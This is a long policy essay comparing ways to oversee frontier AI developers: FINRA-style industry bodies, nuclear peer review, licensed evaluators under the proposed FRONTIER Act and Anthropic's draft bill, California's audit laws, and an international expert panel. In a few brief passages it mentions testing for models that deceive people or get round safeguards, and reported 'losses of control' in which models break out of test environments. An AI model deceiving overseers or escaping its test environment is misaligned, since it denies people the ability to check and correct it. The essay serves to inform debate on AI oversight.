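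Most US federal employees cannot earn more than about $200,000 a year, while experienced AI researchers can earn several times that. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that an industry-funded body could pay market wages. Recent trouble at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, supports this argument. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the Trump administration replaced its original choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months.

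Supporters also want rules that can change in months. A federal agency usually has to publish a draft rule, collect comments, answer them and defend the final rule in court, which can take years. By then, a test of a model's hacking skills may be useless because every new model gets full marks. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) backs a private body for this reason. A year earlier, the same outlet ran an article calling for FINRA's abolition.

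Another argument is that competition gives a developer a selfish reason to pay for a strict reviewer, provided that its rivals face the same one. If one developer spends three extra weeks on safety tests while its rivals release their models, it loses customers, and the public is hardly safer because people use the rivals' models instead. If every developer has to wait three weeks, none of them is at a disadvantage. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, calls this a collective action problem and proposes a private body under federal supervision to solve it.

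### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind and now its chair, combined these arguments in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposed a US standards body, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry, to test the most capable models. The body would set benchmarks, and any model that scored above a threshold would count as "frontier", whether open or closed and whatever its country of origin. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

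Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its safeguards. It would work with government laboratories where national security was at stake. Hassabis suggests updating the tests about once a quarter. Developers would help write them at first, but the body should later create its own secret tests so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just enough for the time AEF-1 suggests, but "up to 30 days" could also allow a review of only four days.

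Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the dangers became serious enough. Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough to become compulsory, and a developer that expected to fail them would have a strong incentive to argue that they weren't. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who runs research at the safety nonprofit LawZero, told Kahn that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

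The essay says only that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, so the companies could hold most of the seats. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis went further and described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize.

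His timing helped, because in June the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic had spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. By comparison, a standing body with published tests looked attractive even to companies that disliked regulation. Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had already asked for a public agency that could block unsafe models. Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. That body would sit under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises FINRA.

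### How FINRA works

Congress passed a law in 1938 that let stockbrokers form associations to police themselves under the SEC. William O. Douglas, who then chaired the commission, compared the government's part to keeping a loaded shotgun behind the door. FINRA, one such association, took its present form in 2007 and now oversees more than 3,000 firms, which pay it fees based mainly on their revenue, staff numbers and trading volume. Almost any firm that buys and sells securities for the public has to belong.

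FINRA writes rules, examines its members and brings cases against those who break them. It can fine or expel a firm and bar a broker from the industry. Panels hear these cases, and the loser can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. So FINRA has something close to an adjudicative mandate, unlike most AI reviewers. It cannot issue subpoenas, but it can bar a broker who refuses to answer its questions. A developer that withdrew from Hassabis's body during the voluntary stage would face no comparable penalty.

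Public governors must outnumber industry governors on FINRA's board, and member firms of different sizes elect some of the industry governors. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that this may not be enough. Public governors can acquire conflicts of interest after they join, and the board's attention may then drift from the public's priorities even though the balance of seats stays the same.

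The SEC must approve most changes to FINRA's rules, and a contested change can take up to 240 days. An AI body that had to submit every new test for this kind of approval could not update its tests each quarter. The supervisor could avoid the delay by approving the procedure for writing tests and leaving the tests to the body. But over time, supervisors tend to want more control. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how the SEC gradually took over decisions that FINRA and similar bodies used to make. Cato accepts that some of this shift was justified, because these bodies can shut firms out of a market.

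Courts have also favored public oversight of private regulators. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision, reasoning that a private body probably cannot expel a firm on its own. Developers would presumably raise the same objection if an AI body could keep a model off the American market, so the compulsory stage of Hassabis's plan needs a public supervisor.

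### A disputed record

FINRA removes some dishonest brokers. In *Reconsidering Securities Industry Bars*, Tierney (2024) studied its disciplinary data and found that it prioritizes bars in cases of overt dishonesty and harm to investors. But much misconduct remains. Using the same public records, the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru reported in 2019 that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of those caught lost their jobs, and 44% of these found another in the industry within a year.

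Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it, and Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, says that its fines are too low. Kahn quotes Bennett's view that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a fine now and then than to comply. A fine deters a firm that thinks this way only if

fine × chance of detection > cost of compliance

Suppose complying with a rule costs a brokerage $10 million, and a firm that breaks it has a one-in-three chance of being caught and fined $15 million. The expected fine is $5 million, so the firm saves money by breaking the rule. To deter this, FINRA would have to raise the fine above $30 million or catch more than two-thirds of breaches. The richest AI developers could pay far larger fines than most brokerages, so an AI body would probably need the power to delay a release.

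FINRA has also been slow to use powers it already has. It gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label, though SLCG advises law firms that work on securities cases. Between 2003 and 2005, FINRA's predecessor received several warnings that Allen Stanford's certificates of deposit were a fraud. Its staff doubted that the certificates fell within its remit, and the $7 billion scheme ran until 2009. An AI body whose charter listed only certain dangers could similarly fail to act on a new one.

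None of this shows that a government agency would have done better. The SEC, which is publicly funded and has wider powers, missed Bernard Madoff's fraud for years despite detailed warnings. FINRA's record suggests that industry funding produces a body that catches crude offenders fairly well but treats its largest members gently.

### How nuclear operators review each other

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators realised that one company's mistake could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees later called them "hostages of each other". By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They fund it themselves, and every operator of an American nuclear plant has joined.

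About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks. It includes engineers from rival plants, who watch the staff at work, read maintenance records and discuss problems with managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. The public never sees the grades, but chief executives hear how their plants compare at a private meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Secrecy encourages staff to be frank, much as legal protection does in an air accident inquiry.

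Peer pressure had limits, because other nuclear companies could embarrass a plant's managers but had no power to close the plant. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its managers did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the management in a letter to the owner's board, and the company's two top executives left.

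Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell steeply in the decades after 1979. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, although the regulator tightened its rules in the same years and owners found that reliable plants made more money. But neither INPO nor the regulator noticed that acid was eating through the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. When workers discovered the hole in 2002, it went almost all the way through.

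Like nuclear operators, AI developers depend on each other's safety, since one disaster could bring harsh rules for everyone. But in 1979 most nuclear operators were local monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could let engineers from other operators inspect their plants. A frontier AI developer that allowed this would be showing its next product to a rival's researchers. The nuclear regulator also sends its own inspectors to every plant, so the public does not depend on INPO's secret grades. Confidential peer review of AI would give the public very little assurance unless the United States also had an AI regulator with its own inspectors.

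### From a federal plan to a private one

Bessent's plan had failed by the end of the summer. 李 relays reporting in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the White House had drafted an executive order, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government took further action.

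On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Google and Anthropic on a standards body. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody has said how it would enforce any of this.

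The founders had also not settled whether the authority would test models itself. Some members of the working group think CAISI lacks the resources for the job and want the new body to add its own tests. They do not expect to cover Meta or most open-source developers at first. Their list of possible leaders includes the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a scientific adviser, METR's founder Beth Barnes, though they had not yet approached everyone on it. A well-known evaluator would lend the authority credibility, but the authority might later have to certify that evaluator's organisation.

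| | FINRA | INPO | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervision | SEC supervises it | Federal regulator inspects the same plants | Federal oversight | None |
| Can a company stay out? | Hardly ever | Not in practice | At first | Apparently |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion | Bad grade, higher premiums | Exclusion from the US market, later on | Undecided |
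| What the public learns | Rules and disciplinary records | Very little | Undecided | Undecided |

As of early December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have announced a launch, though Hassabis told Axios in July that he wanted his proposed body to be working before the end of the year. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, noted in late November that bills in Congress to require independent audits and testing before release had not become law. On 4 December, executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies launched voluntary principles with King Charles at Buckingham Palace. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) describes Hassabis as their most notable industry backer and says that they were not designed to shape future regulation.

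### The White House Accord

On 29 September, five days after the report about the Standards Authority, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, including the two whose leaders had opposed new regulation.

The accord fills one page. People Matters, an Indian business publication, lists the four layers of control that the companies promised:

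1. Internal controls to monitor their models
2. A dedicated oversight team
3. An independent external audit
4. Oversight by the company's board

They also agreed to meet regularly to write safety standards. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", so no court will enforce them. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that he followed up on 4 October with a government task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former SEC chair. The task force will consult companies, consumers, religious groups and others, but Trump announced no power to punish a company that skipped its audit.

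An audit is an outside check against a stated standard, and the signatories have not yet written theirs. Until they do, two auditors could examine the same safeguard and reach opposite conclusions, even if both companies kept their promise to be audited. The Standards Authority could set the standard and decide who is qualified to audit against it. The companies would then have promised an audit, written the standard and certified the auditors without a regulator.

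### Objections and replies

Nguyen and colleagues favour a FINRA-style body but think its designers have left five questions open: independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement. On independence, they compare the plan with the credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. Defenders reply that every regulator risks capture, and that AI companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, which a formal body would bring into the open. That is true, but a body that depends on its members for its budget may still be easier to capture.

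Nguyen and colleagues have a better answer, which is to split the funding. Neutral funders would pay for the standards that define "safe", while AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the evaluations. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points to a working example in accounting. Accounting bodies set up a committee in 1973 to write international standards, and for a quarter of a century it was a club. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until it changed. In 2001 its successor got full-time members, who gave up their ties to accounting firms and drew salaries from a foundation they did not control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. Industry money can therefore support an independent body, but in this case it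 took 28 years and a regulator that could withhold recognition.

Access is a problem because developers grant it one release at a time and can stop. Nguyen and colleagues propose a single agreement covering several years of funding and access, including access to unreleased systems, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. To keep good reviewers, they want stable careers and rules that discourage people from using the job as a route into a frontier developer. The market wages Hassabis proposes would also help keep reviewers, unless the companies offered more.

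A body with early access to every frontier model would also be a prime target for foreign spies, and some of its findings would be state secrets, a problem FINRA has never had. Hassabis would address this by having the body work with federal agencies and national laboratories, but too close a partnership could turn it into an arm of the intelligence services. Nguyen and colleagues propose deciding in advance which results go to the public, which to the developer and which to officials with security clearance.

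Nobody has a settled method of showing that a frontier model is safe, and the model may change after its test. Quarterly updates and secret tests address part of this problem. Nguyen and colleagues would also certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and they want the body to say plainly that its early results are provisional. Buyers may give less weight to a provisional result, but an unqualified certificate that later proved wrong would harm the body much more.

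Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, accepts in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026) that self-regulation can be one part of AI policy, but fears that it will protect a few established companies at the public's expense. Hassabis can answer that he asked for federal oversight and, eventually, compulsory tests. The planned Standards Authority has neither, so Steele's objection applies much more strongly to it. Gadinis worries instead that a body under federal supervision could end up answering to the White House, because he argues that the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve since a Supreme Court ruling in June. A supervisor with narrow powers would reduce this risk. For example, the regulators who oversee the international accounting board have only the power to veto its members.

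Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers on 13 September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes him agreeing that AI needs guardrails but disputing who should write them. His complaint could be right even though Cohere competes with these companies. A month's wait and a large compliance department burden a small developer proportionately more than a large one. The founders would also choose the benchmarks used to decide which rivals must submit.

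Hassabis's exemption for weaker models and his seats for open-source representatives address some of this, but the cartel objection has a precedent in finance. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market were avoiding certain price quotes, which kept their profit margins wide. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police those dealers but had not stopped them. The SEC, its public supervisor, corrected the problem. It censured the organization in 1996 and made it give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry. Public supervision may also matter legally. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, but courts have excused some agreements in the securities industry partly because the SEC oversees them. An unsupervised authority that coordinated a slowdown might not have that defence.

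Allied governments may not accept the body even if it treats American rivals fairly. Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to resist an American, industry-funded judge of international standards. They also doubt that the public will trust a body that tests for the dangers companies and security agencies fear while ignoring jobs and privacy. They would reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protect funding for studies of how AI affects people's rights.

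Kahn suggests strict standards as another way to win foreign acceptance. Many countries rely on the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) judgement of new medicines because its standards are strict, and they might come to rely on a strict AI body too. However, the FDA is a public agency that can keep a drug off the market. In September more than 20 countries and the EU called for binding international oversight by governments to replace corporate self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*. They did so in the same week as news of the plan to drop federal supervision.

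## The case for a public authority with licensed evaluators

In New York State, private garages test cars for exhaust fumes. The state licenses the garages and sets the test, and a car that fails can't get the sticker it needs to stay on the road. Supporters of a public AI authority want a similar division of labour. The government would decide who is qualified to review a frontier developer and what happens after a bad result, and private evaluators would do most of the reviewing.

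The government is needed because it has powers that no private body has. An evaluator working by agreement can only complain when a developer turns it away, while Congress can set a penalty of $1 million a day for refusing. Congress can also give officials the power to take a model off the market, even if its developer never joined a scheme. Voters who think the authority is too soft or too harsh can vote out the politicians responsible for it, a power they don't have over the board of an industry body.

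Private evaluators would have the same advantages in pay and speed as an industry-funded body. One organisation might specialise in biology and another in hacking, so the authority would not need to employ experts in every field.

### Amodei's aviation model

The best-known version of this case comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. For years, Anthropic asked governments for little beyond disclosure because nobody could tell which dangers would appear first or how to test for them, and a badly aimed law might have created paperwork while missing the real risks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that this changed with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find software flaws could disrupt banks and critical infrastructure. He now wants rules for AI like those for aircraft.

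Under his plan, a qualified outsider would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computation. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. The testers could be civil servants or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

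The comparison with aviation is awkward because the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies each new type of airliner before American airlines can fly it, has never had enough engineers to check everything. It therefore authorises some of the manufacturer's own employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing employees approved much of the 737 MAX this way, and FAA staff did not fully understand new flight-control software that contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Amodei's evaluators would not be the developer's employees, which is an improvement, but his agency would still need enough experts of its own to notice when an evaluator had missed something.

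### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The most detailed plan is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July. Its duties grow with the size of the company:

- Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious incidents.
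- A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and hire an outsider every year to check that it follows it.
- A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also retain a licensed "independent verification organisation", or IVO.

The yearly audit checks whether a developer did what its framework promised, while the IVO assesses whether those promises are adequate. Suppose a framework promises to test every model for help with biological weapons by asking it 20 questions. The developer passes the audit if it asks them, but the IVO has to judge whether 20 are enough.

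The IVO's work would go roughly like this:

1. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security licenses organisations that can show they are independent of the AI industry and have an adequate plan for testing.
2. The developer picks one and gives it access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs.
3. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer cannot soften it first.
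4. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will fix. The IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough.
5. The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The bill has an unusual test of whether a developer's precautions are adequate. They are if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose an evaluator expects a model to bring $50 billion of benefits and sees a 2% chance that it causes a $1 trillion disaster:

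0.02 × $1,000 billion = $20 billion, which is less than $50 billion

On a simple reading, the model passes. Few safety testers know how to estimate a product's economic value, so they might rely on the developer's own forecasts. A more optimistic forecast would then allow a more dangerous model to pass.

Emergencies have a separate procedure. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The Secretary may then immediately suspend the model for up to 45 days with a provisional order. The developer can ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must produce the evidence. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on new findings. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

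Developers would also have 72 hours to report a loss of control. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, this would cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, even if nobody is harmed. If that interpretation is right, the 80-odd losses of control that California's attorney general attributes to OpenAI might each have led to a federal report.

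### Anthropic's draft bill and the state laws

By early November Anthropic was circulating its own bill in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes outside evaluators who would register with the Commerce Department, review each large developer regularly and report an imminent risk within 72 hours. The thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion match the FRONTIER Act's. Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model, and no other agency could halt it.

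The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the bill is in line with the policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June. That is partly true, since the framework listed court approval as one option. But the framework also described an agency that could seek to stop further releases when a developer had skipped its evaluation or given the evaluator too little time or access. Under the draft, the government could block a model only over an imminent danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape, so a developer that gave its evaluator four days instead of 20 could apparently keep its model on sale.

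A judge is harder for a president to pressure than a cabinet secretary, and federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours. The difficulty is that Commerce would have to persuade the judge, mostly from test results, that an unprecedented disaster was close. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents disclosed by the leading laboratories has caused harm on that scale.

California has already passed a weaker scheme. On 9 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, neither of which requires companies to be audited. From January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone selling audits of compliance with the state's AI rules to register first. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, auditors may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible at the client for the same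 matter in the past 12 months. SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier of state-approved independent verification organizations (IVOs).

Illinois also passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, this year. Amodei counts it among the transparency laws Anthropic helped pass, along with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The table compares the schemes that accredit evaluators.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft bill | California's AB 1405 and SB 813 |
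|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Not passed | Private draft | Law, taking effect in stages |
| Who accredits evaluators | Commerce Department, by licence | Commerce Department, by registration | State agency registers auditors; IVO status is optional |
| Who picks the evaluator | The developer | Apparently the developer | The company that wants an audit |
| Who receives the findings | Commerce and the developer together; the public sees a redacted copy | Commerce, within 72 hours, if the risk is imminent | The company that ordered the audit |
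| Who can halt a model | Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Nobody, under these laws |

### Legal protection in return for review

The nonprofit Fathom came up with the idea of IVOs. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the bill's source. The idea draws on "regulatory markets", a proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. The government states the result it wants, for example that a model should not help a novice make a pathogen, and licenses private organisations to work out the tests. These organisations compete for developers' business and lose their licences if they do the job badly. Developers who volunteer for review get some protection from lawsuits in return.

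The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes an early version of the bill that gave developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model if an approved private body had certified it. A patient injured by a certified model might have had no claim against its developer. The laws Newsom signed are more modest, and according to Mondaq, an audit can help reduce a company's liability.

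A legal benefit of this kind probably buys both cooperation and lenient reviewers. A developer deciding whether to volunteer can reckon its average gain as

chance of passing × value of the protection − cost of the review

A bigger reward for passing review attracts more developers, but it also gives them more reason to seek out a lenient evaluator. Suppose a review costs $5 million, and a strict evaluator would pass a developer half the time and a lenient one 95% of the time. If the protection gained by passing is worth $8 million, the developer loses $1 million on average with the strict evaluator and gains $2.6 million with the lenient one, so it volunteers only for the lenient review. If the protection is worth $30 million, the developer gains $10 million on average with the strict evaluator and $23.5 million with the lenient one. The strict review is now worthwhile, but the advantage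 of choosing the lenient one has grown from $3.6 million to $13.5 million.

New York's garages had the same problem. Victor Bennett and three other researchers studied 28 million emissions tests and reported in 2013 that garages with more competitors passed more cars. Those garages were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. The pressure on AI evaluators could well be stronger, because a single frontier developer might supply half of an evaluator's income, while a driver is only one of a garage's thousands of customers. Nobody can measure this pressure yet, because no licensed market for AI review exists.

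Anthropic's framework calls this danger "evaluator shopping". It suggests that an agency rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign the best ones to developers at random in high-stakes cases. In the example, a developer with an even chance of getting either evaluator would still gain $16.75 million on average from the $30 million protection, so it would still volunteer, but it couldn't choose the lenient evaluator. The draft bill seems less strict. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that developers could pay evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Even on a flat fee, an evaluator may want the developer to hire it again.

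The FRONTIER Act compels the largest developers to take part, so it doesn't need to reward them and gives legal protection to the evaluator instead. Someone harmed in a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only over death or serious injury, and only by proving wilful misconduct. This should attract cautious organisations to a business in which one missed danger might otherwise bankrupt them. But an evaluator that was merely careless would pay the victims nothing, so its main reason to be careful has to be the threat of losing its licence.

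Compelling developers to cooperate looks better than offering them immunity, because immunity leaves injured people to bear the losses when a reviewer makes a mistake. Anthropic's framework similarly rejects any immunity or safe harbour for developers that comply.

### Political control

Anthropic's dispute with the Trump administration shows why a developer might fear a public authority. The company objected to the Pentagon using its Claude models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk. In March, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked both measures and wrote that they appeared "designed to punish Anthropic", according to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*. Associated Press' *Appeals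 court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* (2026) reports that judges in Washington let the Pentagon's blacklisting stand in April.

In June, the Commerce Department issued an export-control order on two of Anthropic's models. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* explains that the order only barred foreign nationals from using them, and that Anthropic responded by switching them off for everyone. Both federal bills would put the same department in charge.

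Supporters reply that officials already have this kind of power, and that a statute would limit it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to tell Congress about an order within three days and state what the developer must do to have it lifted. No other official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophe. These limits would have helped Anthropic in June, at least if the government's real reason was the danger of the models. They would not have affected the Pentagon dispute, which was about what the government buys.

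The safeguards also have a gap, because no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional claims. A vindictive Secretary could therefore freeze a model for 45 days, compared with 18 days for the June freeze. Anthropic's judge would close this gap, but neither bill addresses the danger that an administration might protect a favoured company by doing nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could send evidence of legal violations to state attorneys general, but only the Secretary could suspend the model. The usual remedy would be an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms, but if the law professor Stavros Gadinis is right about the Supreme Court's June ruling, a president could now control those members too.

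### Reviews behind closed doors

The federal government has begun reviewing models without waiting for Congress. Allison Mollenkamp of CQ Roll Call reported in June that Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. The freeze on Anthropic's models and the restricted launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 followed, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls them "improvised regulation".

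There is a good argument for letting security officials do some of this work, because they know which vulnerabilities matter and what foreign hackers can already do, and they can't publish a test of either without helping an attacker. But after a secret review, outsiders cannot tell whether officials found the model safe, found a flaw they would like to exploit themselves, or didn't look very hard. After the June freeze, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI argued that the government needs to deal with the security risks of advanced models, but should do so openly and on a sound legal basis. It called the June draft that became the FRONTIER Act the best attempt so far.

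A sensible compromise would leave the classified tests to security agencies and give the rest to licensed evaluators, who would have a duty to publish. The FRONTIER Act does some of this. It exempts IVO reports from freedom-of-information requests but requires the developer to publish a redacted version and the Secretary to publish final orders. Congress would hear about a provisional order, but the public might never learn of one that expired after 45 days.

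### Thin expertise and small developers

Commerce may not have the people to run any of this. Its testing centre has had trouble keeping a director, and the FRONTIER Act would give the new Under Secretary 180 days to write rules for a profession that barely exists. Supporters answer that it takes fewer specialists to license evaluators than to replace them. The bill also lets expert panels advise on licences, and requires Congress's auditors to report every year on whether there are enough licensed evaluators to meet demand and how independent they are from the AI industry. The supporters' argument seems sound but incomplete, since the 737 MAX shows that delegation can go wrong when an agency doesn't understand the work it delegates.

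To allow for the shortage of evaluators, the bill delays the duty to retain an IVO until at least a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for clients. An administration that disliked the scheme could therefore keep the duty from ever beginning by licensing nobody. According to Anthropic's framework, a mature supply of evaluators does not exist yet. The framework proposes public or pooled funding to build one, and would eventually let a government agency do the evaluations itself.

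A complex process would also burden small companies more than large ones, as it would under an industry body. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams for it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that the Act hardly affects start-ups. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, says it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

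The thresholds may be too generous. A developer has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test, so a laboratory that had spent $10 billion on a powerful model but sold almost nothing would not even need a safety framework. Anthropic's framework would cover that laboratory, because it applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The FRONTIER Act also lets the Under Secretary raise its thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training methods let smaller companies build dangerous models, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

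### After the midterm elections

The Congress elected on 3 November 2026 takes office on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to two House committees on the day it was introduced. Obernolte and Trahan will almost certainly have to start again. By late November, Congress had not made any independent audit compulsory. In the Senate, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International.

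The dispute over state law is a bigger obstacle than company opposition. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act's independent audits in September, its first support for a federal mandate of this kind. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a commission of House Democrats opposed the act's June draft within hours of its release. That draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. The FRONTIER Act overrides state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports where they concern catastrophic risk, and sets no end date. Software companies want a single set of rules. Their trade association opposed California's two laws, arguing that they would add to a patchwork, as Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports.

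On 18 September Newsom ordered California officials to bring some of the deadlines in state law forward by about a year. His order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies. If a new Congress passed the FRONTIER Act unchanged, California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue, because the bill leaves in place state laws that apply to every kind of business. But the Act would probably block Newsom's plan for resident evaluators.

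## The case for an international panel of experts

Evaluators licensed in Washington would answer to American officials, but people in most countries use American models. When Anthropic switched off two of its models during the June freeze, customers abroad lost access too, and few of their governments could judge whether the danger was real. The risks also cross borders, since a criminal in one country can use a model built in a second to attack a hospital in a third. Supporters of an international panel therefore want experts from many countries to examine the evidence together and report to every government at once.

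Few governments could review the safety of advanced AI alone. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that take no part in the main discussions of AI governance.

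Including members from more countries could make reviews more accurate as well as more acceptable. Models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so a reviewer who tests only in English could approve a system that is unsafe in Swahili. A Californian tester may also fail to recognize an East African scam that runs through mobile money services they have never used.

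The political argument is that states accept findings they helped commission. A government that helped choose the questions and commented on the drafts will find it harder to dismiss the answers as a rival's propaganda. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) argues that countries needed a shared scientific understanding before they could make progress together on climate change, biodiversity and radiation. The usual model for such a panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC).

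### How the climate panel divides the work

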